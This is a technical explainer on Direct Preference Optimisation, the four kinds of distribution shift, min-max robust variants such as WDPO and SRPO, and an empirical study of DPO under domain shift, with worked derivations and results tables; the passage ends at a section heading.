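# Min-max robust objectives for offline preference optimisation of language models, compared with DPO under distribution shift

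## Learning from a fixed set of preferences, and what can shift afterwards

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model towards the kind of answer people prefer. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, further training on good example answers. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), one of the simplest methods, fits the model to a fixed collection of compared answers with a single loss function. That collection reflects particular prompts, answers and judges, all of which may differ when people later use the model. Min-max variants of DPO aim to handle this shift by training the model on a worst case, within stated limits, instead of on the average of the data. They differ mainly in what they allow to change in the worst case.

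### From compared answers to a trained model

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a judgement about which response is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A human labeller prefers the first.

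The two responses come from a language model called the behaviour policy, written μ. A "policy" here is a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The behaviour policy is often not the model that developers go on to train. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, used a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an unknown large model. For a second task, summarising Reddit posts, it used judgements that other researchers had gathered on the output of a different but similarly trained model.

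The older way to use such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference policy π_ref, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data.

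### The DPO loss, step by step

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their reward scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

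A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show at most the relative rewards of responses to the same prompt.

Next comes the goal of the last phase of RLHF, written as a formula. The policy should earn a high reward without straying from the reference policy:

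maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log( π / π_ref ). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution. Change the sign and divide by β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log( π / π_ref ) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β) attached to π_ref. Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution. The objective is then the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, the best policy is:

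π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy picks the better response 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1.

The formula is hard to use as it stands, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. DPO turns it round and expresses the reward through the policy:

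r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

When this expression replaces r in the Bradley-Terry model, the term with Z(x) appears once for each response and cancels. The probability that the labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is then σ(m), where m is the margin:

m = β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

DPO's entire objective is the logistic loss −log σ(m), averaged over the dataset. Minimising it fits the policy by maximum likelihood. The quantity β · log( π / π_ref ) serves as an implicit reward, so a DPO-trained model can score responses as well as write them.

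Suppose, for a single pair, that β = 0.1 and the preferred response has a log-probability of −42 under the reference policy and −40 under the model in training, a gain of 2. The rejected response has gone from −50 to −53, a drop of 3. The margin m is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the model's predicted chance of the observed judgement is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, when the model and reference were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.97. The gradient for each pair is weighted by σ(−m), here 0.38, so pairs the model orders wrongly get more weight than pairs it orders correctly.

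The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If both responses had become less likely, with log-ratios of −3 for the preferred one and −8 for the rejected one, the loss would still be 0.47, and the lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody compared. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy example of this problem with three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third none, and the data contain one judgement, that the first beats the second. A policy that puts 10% on the first answer and 90% on the third minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that puts everything on the first. RLHF would exclude that outcome, since its explicit KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference policy never gives. The two methods share an optimum in theory, but DPO allows other solutions when the comparisons don't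 cover all the possible answers.

### What "offline" leaves out

Offline preference optimisation trains a model on a fixed set of compared responses, with no new human labels and, in its plain form, no new samples from the model itself. The lack of new samples separates DPO from RLHF more sharply than the lack of new labels does. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model in RLHF usually learns from the same comparisons. In RLHF, however, the policy keeps generating new responses and the reward model keeps scoring them. In hybrids such as iterative DPO, developers periodically sample new pairs from the current model and rank them, often with a reward model or another language model as the judge.

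People accept a fixed dataset because it makes training much easier. Human judgements are expensive, while public preference datasets are free. Training needs no generation step and no reward network in memory, and the loss is an ordinary classification loss. However, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that offline training performed worse than online training. They trained T5 language models on four open preference datasets, using the same loss for both methods, a close relative of DPO's. At the same KL distance from the starting model, the online version generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Neither the narrower coverage of the offline data nor its lower quality convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when the compared responses came from a distribution close to the starting model. The models were small by present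 standards, and the researchers warn that the results might differ somewhat for state-of-the-art models.

So the origin of the responses matters even when nothing about the users has changed.

### Four kinds of shift

A record in the dataset is the result of several random draws. A prompt comes from some distribution of prompts, two responses come from the behaviour policy, and a judgement comes from whoever is judging. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, both write the data as a product of these factors:

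P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = P(x) · μ(y₁|x) · μ(y₂|x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂)

Here c records which response won. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds an initial draw of the user group from which the record comes. After training, any of these draws may change while the others stay the same.

Prompt shift is a change in what people ask. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a test of it in which a model is trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same labellers judged both sets, so a change of taste cannot explain any drop in performance. Rafailov and colleagues had used a similar shift from Reddit to news to test whether DPO generalises.

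Response shift is a change in the answers being compared. Another experiment in the same 2024 paper keeps the prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, but uses new responses from two versions of the language model Llama 3, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training alone causes response shift, even when the users and topics stay the same, because a policy that moves away from its reference starts to write answers unlike those in the dataset.

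In preference shift, the prompt and both responses stay the same but the preference label changes. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a training population that mostly favours one completion of a prompt and a later population that favours the other. A model that fits the first population well will then serve the second badly. Kim and colleagues also count noise as preference shift, since a language model acting as judge makes errors and an annotator may decide differently on another day. The same mathematics can cover all these cases, because the label probabilities are off in each. In practice the problems differ, because noise obscures what people wanted, whereas a change in preferences makes correct labels out of date.

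Group shift is a change in the proportions of different groups of users. Suppose 90% of professionals prefer a terse answer to a detailed one, but only 20% of beginners do. If professionals supply 80% of the training judgements, 76% of those judgements favour the terse answer. If professionals make up only 30% of the eventual users, 41% of users prefer it. The majority preference has reversed even though nobody has changed their mind. In pooled data, this looks exactly like a preference shift, and telling the two apart requires a record of who made each judgement.

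The literature uses "out-of-distribution" for any of the four shifts, and the terms for them overlap. Xu and colleagues use "preference shift" when users vary by region, demography or language, much of which Jian and Yang would count as a change in group proportions. This loose usage makes it harder to interpret results that seem to conflict. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* reports that DPO's implicit reward does worse than an explicit reward model under both prompt shift and response shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that implicit reward models are weaker when the shift is at the level of tokens, the word fragments that make up a text, but as good or better when the subject area changes. Saying only that one method "generalises worse out of distribution" would misrepresent at least one of these results.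 An earlier study of explicit reward models, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), avoided this problem by shifting prompts and responses separately, for instance by changing the language of one but not the other.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the training data. This is the right thing to do if future data follow the same distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics behind most min-max variants, drops that assumption. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and the variance of demand are known. The general form, with the DPO loss in place, is:

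minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in U of the average DPO loss of model θ under Q

U = all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P for the distribution of the training data and D for a measure of distance between distributions. The ambiguity set U has radius ρ. The "adversary" that picks Q is the maximisation inside the minimisation. When ρ is zero, Q can only be P, and the problem reduces to DPO. A larger radius covers more of the distributions the model might face later and makes training more cautious.

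Three choices of D recur in work on DPO.

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.
- KL divergence is the average, under the adversary's distribution, of the logarithm of its ratio to the training distribution.
- Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one distribution into the other, as if moving sand from one pile to another, given a price for each move.

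Suppose that 80% of the training prompts are coding questions and 20% are medical questions, and that the mix later becomes even. The total variation distance is 0.3, because that much probability has moved from coding to medical questions. The KL divergence is 0.22. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 times the distance the researcher assigns between a coding question and a medical one.

Suppose candidate model A has a loss of 0.30 on coding questions and 0.90 on medical ones, while candidate model B has losses of 0.45 and 0.55 respectively.

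| Share of medical questions | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (training mix) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.55 |

DPO would select A, which has the lower average loss on the training mix. An adversary free to choose any mix would make every prompt medical, and B is clearly the better choice in that case. With a limited adversary, the choice depends on the radius, and B is better only if the adversary may move more than a tenth of the total probability. If the mix never changes, B's average loss is 0.05 higher than A's.

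The example also shows a weakness in the approach. The adversary gives more weight to data with high loss, whatever the cause. When people split evenly over a pair, no model can get its expected DPO loss on that pair below 0.69, the value at a margin of zero. If the medical questions have a high loss only because doctors disagree about them, extra weight on them has no benefit. Kim and colleagues similarly object that adversaries that act on the whole data distribution may put weight on prompts or responses that will hardly ever occur, which makes the training overly conservative.

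The example contains no legal questions, so whether the adversary can introduce them depends on the choice of distance. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, the ambiguity set, "not only its radius, defines the protected shift". KL divergence is infinite if the adversary puts probability where the training distribution has none. With a finite dataset at the centre, a KL adversary can therefore only reweight existing records, and increasing ρ will never make it produce a legal question. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes the corresponding statistical point that KL sets typically fail as confidence sets for the unknown true distribution, whereas properly calibrated Wasserstein sets succeed. A Wasserstein adversary can move probability to a new prompt near an existing one. Whether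 that prompt resembles anything a person would ask depends on how distance between prompts is defined, and a distance between the numerical representations of two texts may not match what people regard as similar.

### What the adversary can control

Most methods in this field let the adversary change the data. Xu and colleagues' WDPO and KLDPO place a Wasserstein ball and a KL ball, respectively, around the full distribution of prompts, responses and labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball and specifically targets shifts in the prompts. Such broad adversaries can be used without a theory of what will change, but they concentrate the allowed shift wherever the loss rises fastest.

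A more limited adversary can change only the proportions of known user groups. Group-robust DPO, as Jian and Yang describe it, minimises the loss under the worst mix of groups and keeps the data within each group fixed. This suits the case of professionals and beginners above, provided the dataset records which group each user belongs to.

Kim and colleagues confine the adversary to the labels. They reason that developers can control how they collect prompts and responses, and that more data will reduce the uncertainty there, while human judgement stays noisy however much they collect. This argument is convincing for errors in the training set but less so for deployment, where the prompts come from users. Jian and Yang therefore give their method separate adversaries for group proportions, prompts and labels, each with its own radius. Because they hold that an offline dataset fixes the compared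 pairs, they leave the distribution of responses unchanged, so even this method does not model response shift.

In other methods the adversary is a second policy. One possible motive is a flaw in the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a reward score and so cannot represent cyclic preferences. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three people, each with consistent preferences, whose pooled judgements favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each by two to one. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward score and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time against the strongest rival policy, which is again a min-max problem. Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) belongs to this family, and its rival policy revises the first policy's answers.

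Finally, the adversary may control the reward. Many reward functions fit the same finite set of comparisons, and a pessimistic method optimises the policy against the least favourable of them. In the toy case with three answers, the data contain no comparison involving the third, so the adversary may assign it a very low reward without contradicting any judgement. A policy that has moved 90% of its probability to the third answer would then score badly, and training would pull it back towards answers that people have compared.

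## How far DPO falls on prompts from another domain

Whether a min-max method is worth using depends first on how much performance ordinary DPO loses when the prompts change. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this loss for two open language models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained each model on preferences from one domain, the source, and tested it on both that domain and a second one, the target.

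The models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which are pre-trained but not fine-tuned. In the first experiment, a model learned to summarise Reddit posts using about 92,000 human comparisons, then was tested on summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the second, it learned from answers on AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, then answered questions from AskCulinary, a cooking forum. In the third, it learned from comparisons of safer and less safe replies to prompts about cybercrime, then was tested on prompts about violence and physical harm.

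Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, was a baseline and usually the first stage of training. The second stage used one of five preference objectives. Three are offline: DPO; Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable; and odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference policy. The other two, PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), are online. GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

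GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and forum answers by comparing each model output with a human-written one, in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the model output. For the forum experiment, three people per domain checked 60 pairs each. They agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time and with one another 69% to 77%. The summaries, where the largest effects appeared, had no such check, although earlier researchers had compared GPT-4 with human judges on that task. In the safety experiment, the score is the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

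### From Reddit posts to news articles

The table gives the Llama model's win rates after training on Reddit data alone. Each preference method was applied after SFT on Reddit summaries.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT only | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
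| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

DPO scores highest on Reddit, but its score drops about eight times as much as GRPO's when the prompts are news articles. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods over-specialise in the source domain. However, DPO, PPO and GRPO score within 1.6 points of one another on news articles, which is too close to rank them.

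A developer choosing a summariser for news needs the score on news, where the three methods are about equal. The gap between the Reddit and news scores is useful for a developer who has only the Reddit results and wants to know how far to trust them as a forecast. DPO's Reddit score would be a very misleading forecast. But a method can also get a small or negative gap by doing badly on Reddit, as PPO did here. SFT had brought the model to 59.57% on Reddit, and PPO then lowered it to 44.30%, which the researchers attribute partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability.

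Relative to the SFT stage, where all these runs began, DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of its improvement carried over. GRPO added 3 points on Reddit and 23 on news. The base model, which had seen no preference data, already had a gap of 29 points between the two domains. Each win rate is measured against human summaries from the same domain, so part of every gap may reflect how hard the human news summaries are to beat.

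The two datasets also differ in more than their prompts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, describes its own cross-dataset tests as a compound shift, because response styles, labelling procedures and preferences may change along with the prompts.

With the same loss and the same Reddit comparisons, DPO's win rate on news depended heavily on the starting model. When DPO was applied directly to the base model, without SFT, its win rate was 85.17% on Reddit but only 38.29% on news. When an SFT stage on both Reddit and news summaries came first, the win rate on news rose to 68.50%, the best for Llama without synthetic data and ahead of every PPO and GRPO run. The gap between Reddit and news was still 19 points. The mixed SFT stage requires human-written news summaries but no preference labels for them.

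More news data in the first stage didn't always help. SFT on news alone, followed by DPO on Reddit, reached 56.82% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between the two steps raised that to 65.56%.

On OLMo, the large gap appeared where DPO had learned the Reddit task well, which makes it harder to treat the gap as a fixed property of DPO. With Reddit data only, DPO's gap was at most one point in either direction, with or without SFT first. In the run without SFT, DPO hardly changed the model's Reddit score (41.10%, against 41.78% for the base model), so the model had barely specialised to Reddit. After SFT on news, DPO on Reddit preferences took OLMo to 91.00% on Reddit and 60.40% on news, a gap of more than 30 points.

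### Is offline training to blame?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to where the training responses come from. An offline method such as DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred responses, including habits peculiar to Reddit. An online method such as GRPO has no fixed set of responses to over-learn, and its KL penalty limits how far the model can drift.

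The explanation is plausible, and there is related evidence about DPO's loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined during DPO training. Probability was moving to responses outside the dataset, even on training prompts. The paper attributes this to the form of the loss as well as the offline setting, which fits the three-answer toy example in the previous section. This is response shift, though, so it doesn't by itself predict how well a model will perform on a news article.

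The comparison with GRPO also changes the optimiser and the learning rate, as well as the source of the responses. GRPO's learning rate was a tenth of DPO's, but a low learning rate can't fully explain the result, since KTO's was slightly lower still and it had a gap of 30 points. The online runs were also surprisingly weak on Reddit, the domain they were trained on. GRPO finished 27 points behind DPO there, whereas Tang and colleagues had found online training better on the domains it was trained for.

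*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tests fresh sampling more cleanly, again on Reddit summaries. It uses DPO in both conditions, with the same hyperparameters, starting model and human data, and changes only the training pairs. Online DPO beat offline DPO across three random seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any extra human data. Given how much fresh sampling helped on these in-domain prompts, the low Reddit scores of PPO and GRPO in the 2026 study are probably partly due to how those methods were tuned. Repeating this experiment with news articles as the test set would isolate the effect of sampling under prompt shift.

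In the earliest test of DPO on news articles, its win rate fell less than PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues reported a drop from about 61% on Reddit to 36% on news for DPO, and from 57% to 26% for PPO. They called this "initial evidence" that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did not test DPO, but they found similar gaps on the same transfer for SFT, PPO and a method that picks the best of 16 samples. PPO generalised better than SFT only on their hardest test, which used instructions with several dependent steps, and it produced less varied summaries.

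These experiments support the claim that DPO can raise the source score much more than the target score, and that the difference varies with the model, the SFT stage and the competing method's tuning. They do not support the broader claim that offline training generalises badly.

### From engineering to cooking, and from cybercrime to violence

The forum experiment showed almost no fall in win rate on the new domain. Llama trained with SFT and DPO on AskEngineers won 60.73% of comparisons on AskEngineers and 61.45% on AskCulinary. For nearly all methods, the win rates on the two forums differed by no more than eight points, and the base model already did better on cooking questions than on engineering ones.

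The researchers suspected that the ordinary judge was missing differences between the models' answers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model trained on engineering answers wrote that the vegetables stop the bird sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke. Models also trained on cooking answers mentioned stock, gravy and flavour. The ordinary judge rated both kinds of answer as helpful. Instructing the judge to favour a professional culinary style and mark down engineering jargon lowered the DPO model's win rate on cooking questions from 61.45% to 57.62%.

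Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that an insensitive judge had hidden part of the gap. The evidence is suggestive at best. The new instructions also lowered the scores of models that had gone through SFT on cooking answers, by about 3 points, though that training should have taught them the style. The revised score is also still only about 3 points from the engineering result, and the two scores come from differently worded judges. The gap may be small just because moving from one Reddit advice forum to another is easy.

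The safety experiment is hard to interpret for another reason. SFT on replies to cybercrime prompts left both models with target scores of around 40%, so the moderation tool flagged most of their replies to prompts about violence. The researchers concluded that refusals had failed to transfer. But the scores on cybercrime were also below 50%, and a model that has barely learned to refuse one kind of request has little to transfer to another. The labels record only which of two replies is safer, and the safer one may still be harmful.

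Preference training helped OLMo. DPO without SFT reached 55.20% on cybercrime and 58.12% on violence, and KTO without SFT reached 74.52% and 76.49%, so neither method scored lower on the new domain. When DPO followed SFT on a mixture of the two domains, the cybercrime score rose to 82.72%, but the gap between domains was 17 points. As with the summaries, better in-domain performance came with a larger gap.

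### Ranking, answer formats and retained skills

Some other recent results look better for DPO, partly because they measure something different. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests how well a model ranks answers by its implicit reward. It compares six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, with explicit reward models built from the same starting points.

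| Test after training on UltraFeedback | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects depended on the direction of the transfer. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model were close to chance on general chat and code, at 51.7% and 50.5%. In a small controlled test with statements of agreement and disagreement, the implicit reward correctly ranked every original pair but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs.

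These accuracies poorly predict what a model will write. The same paper includes a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point once and returning to the start. The implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model could not produce any correct routes.

Two further studies evaluated generated answers. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) trained vision-language models on reasoning tasks with one answer format and tested them on another. DPO did better than SFT on the new format, and DPO with an added SFT loss did best. *RoadMapper* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-32B, which is about four times the size of the models above, to write plans for solving research problems. Its score on school mathematics fell from 79.83% to 78.11%, but its scores rose from 69.56% to 71.90% on basic programming and from 83.50% to 85.50% on LiveBench, a broad benchmark.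 So DPO on a narrow task need not damage a model's other skills, but these benchmarks don't test whether people would prefer its answers on unfamiliar prompts.

### Labels from a teacher model

Pseudo-labelling, like min-max training, can prepare a model for new prompts without fresh human labels. A larger language model, the teacher, supplies training data for the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write three answers to each prompt from the target domain. They paired each answer, as the preferred response, with the original human-written answer as the rejected one. No person or reward model ranked the pairs. They then trained the smaller model on this synthetic data, using SFT and preference training.

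With these pairs, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.09% to 78.50% for Llama and reached 72.26% for OLMo. SFT on the teacher's news summaries reached 83.37% for Llama, so the gain did not come from DPO. With only a tenth of the synthetic data, DPO still reached 77.08%.

A stronger teacher might improve any model, whatever the domain of its examples, so a control run trained DPO on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts instead. Its win rate on news was 62.88%, 4.79 points higher than with the original Reddit data. Switching the teacher's examples from Reddit to news added another 15.62 points. By this count, about three quarters of the total gain came from matching the domain.

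The size of the gain still depends heavily on the judge. In a sample of 200 synthetic news pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. The same judge then scored the trained models by comparing their summaries with the human ones. A model that learns to imitate the teacher on news articles will do well on that test, whether or not newspaper readers would prefer its summaries.

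Imitation also made the summaries much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, and 0.07 after DPO on the teacher's pairs. SFT on the teacher's summaries also gave 0.07, so most of this loss came from the data. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with synthetic data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all received summaries that followed the same template, beginning "The article discusses". About 10% of the summaries used it, close to the teacher's rate, compared with 0.2% of the human ones. Some uniformity may be acceptable in news summaries, and the researchers suggest it could go with more consistent facts, but it would be a serious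 problem in creative writing.

On safety, the synthetic data brought almost every method on Llama above 95% on prompts about violence. On OLMo, SFT on the teacher's replies reached 95.64%, but DPO on the teacher's pairs then reduced this to 63.14%. KTO and ORPO stayed above 95% with the same synthetic data. DPO can evidently undo good behaviour even when its training prompts come from the right domain, although this did not happen on Llama.

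Karouzos and colleagues measured the problem but tested no min-max objective, so their results don't show whether SRPO, WDPO or a similar method would reduce it. The results can still serve as baselines for such methods. On the Llama news test, DPO reaches 58.09% with Reddit data alone, 68.50% with human-written news summaries added to the SFT stage, and 78.50% with a teacher's pairs. The two higher figures require material from the new domain before training begins, which developers can collect if they know their users will bring news articles. Min-max training is meant for developers who don't know what is coming, so the relevant comparison for them is DPO on the original data.

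## A min-max game between a model that writes and a model that revises

*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere, introduced a method of the same name, SRPO. It trains on the same fixed comparisons as DPO but uses two policies, a writer and a reviser. The writer answers the prompt. The reviser, which acts as the adversary, takes the prompt and the answer and learns to produce a version that people would prefer. The writer learns to give answers that leave the reviser little to improve.

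Choi and colleagues show that the solution to this game does not depend on the behaviour policy μ, which generated the compared responses. They expect this to make the model more robust on unfamiliar tasks. The independence holds under ideal conditions, but it concerns shifts in the responses, and the theory does not guarantee robustness when the prompts change.

Language models produce one token at a time, each conditioned on their own earlier output, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. A model that can revise has a chance to recover. Training it by imitation would require pairs of flawed and corrected answers, which are expensive to collect, and the model might learn to ignore the flawed answer. Preference data are more plentiful, and every record already contains a worse and a better answer to the same prompt.

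### The objective

Let p(y′ beats y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y′ to response y. The writer is π(y|x), and the reviser, which also reads the writer's answer, is π†(y′|y, x). For each prompt x, SRPO's objective is:

minimise over π, maximise over π†: average of p(y′ beats y | x) − β · KL( π† ‖ π_ref ) + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average runs over answers y from the writer and revisions y′ from the reviser. The reviser maximises the chance that people prefer its revision, minus a penalty for moving away from its reference policy. The writer minimises the same quantity, so its own penalty has a plus sign. The objective uses no reward score, and the preferences p can take any form, including cycles.

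### Solving the game

For a fixed prompt and a fixed answer y, the reviser faces the RLHF problem with p in place of the reward. The same steps that gave DPO's optimal policy therefore give the reviser's best response:

π†(y′|y, x) = π_ref(y′|y, x) · exp( p(y′ beats y | x)/β ) / Z(y, x)

Z(y, x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible revisions. When the reviser plays this best response, its part of the objective equals β · log Z(y, x). This value is large when the reference policy is likely to produce a revision that people prefer to y, so it measures how much room for improvement y leaves.

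The writer now has to minimise the average of β · log Z(y, x) plus its own KL penalty. This is the RLHF problem once more, with −β · log Z(y, x) as the reward, and its solution is:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / ( Z(y, x) · C(x) )

C(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The writer starts from the reference policy and gives less weight to answers with more room for improvement. Since any response beats a copy of itself half the time, Z(y, x) is proportional to π_ref(y|y, x) / π†(y|y, x). The writer therefore gives more weight to answers that the reviser is more likely than the reference policy to repeat unchanged.

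Neither formula is usable directly, because Z and C involve every possible response. DPO removed its normalising term by subtracting one response's equation from the other's, and SRPO does something similar. Write w(y) for the writer's log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and v(y′|y) for the reviser's, log( π†(y′|y, x) / π_ref(y′|y, x) ). Taking logarithms of the two solutions, and leaving out x, gives:

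p(y′ beats y)/β = v(y′|y) + log Z(y)

log Z(y) = −w(y) − log C

Substituting the second line into the first removes Z:

p(y′ beats y)/β = v(y′|y) − w(y) − log C

The same equation holds with y and y′ exchanged. Subtracting that version removes C, and since the two win probabilities sum to one, the result is:

p(y′ beats y) = 1/2 + (β/2) · [ v(y′|y) + w(y′) − v(y|y′) − w(y) ]

The preference probability now depends only on quantities that a language model can compute for two given responses.

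In the derivation, the writer's log-ratio for y′ has a plus sign and the one for y has a minus sign. Choi and colleagues print the population formula with these signs swapped, in both the preprint and the 2025 conference version of *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*. Their loss for training data and the intermediate steps of their proof have the correct signs, so this looks like a misprint. Implementing the printed formula would train the writer towards the responses people rejected.

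### One squared loss

The equation has to hold for every pair of responses, so SRPO minimises the squared difference between its two sides. A dataset contains judgements, not probabilities, but this does no harm. Replacing p with a label of 1 or 0 adds p(1 − p) to the expected squared error, and no policy can change that amount. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss, up to a constant factor, is:

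joint loss = ( β · [ v(y⁺|y⁻) + w(y⁺) − v(y⁻|y⁺) − w(y⁻) ] − 1 )²

Suppose β = 0.1 and the writer's log-ratio is 2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The reviser's log-ratio is 3 for the preferred response when it is shown the rejected one, and −2 for the rejected response when it is shown the preferred one. The bracket is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. With the writer terms swapped, the bracket would be 2 and the loss 0.64, even though both policies have moved in the right direction.

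Both policies therefore minimise an ordinary regression loss on the fixed dataset. The algebra has eliminated the adversary, so training involves no contest between two models. The loss is zero once the bracket reaches its finite target of 1/β, whereas DPO's logistic loss on a single judgement keeps falling as the margin grows.

A second loss trains the reviser alone. Comparing a revision y′ with the option of leaving y unchanged removes Z without involving the writer:

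p(y′ beats y) = 1/2 + β · [ v(y′|y) − v(y|y) ]

SRPO again squares the difference between the two sides, once with the rejected response as the draft and once with the preferred one. The full loss is a weighted sum:

SRPO loss = (1 − α) · joint loss + α · reviser loss

One passage in the paper applies α to the joint loss instead, but the theorem, the training algorithm and the experiments on α use the version above.

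In practice a single network plays both roles. As a writer it receives only the prompt, and as a reviser it receives the prompt and a draft, which the summarisation template labels as an example summary. After training, the same network can write an answer, revise it, and revise the revision. Training requires more computation than DPO because each pair needs six log-probabilities from the model, two for the writer and four for the reviser, rather than DPO's two.

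### What the mixing weight has to do

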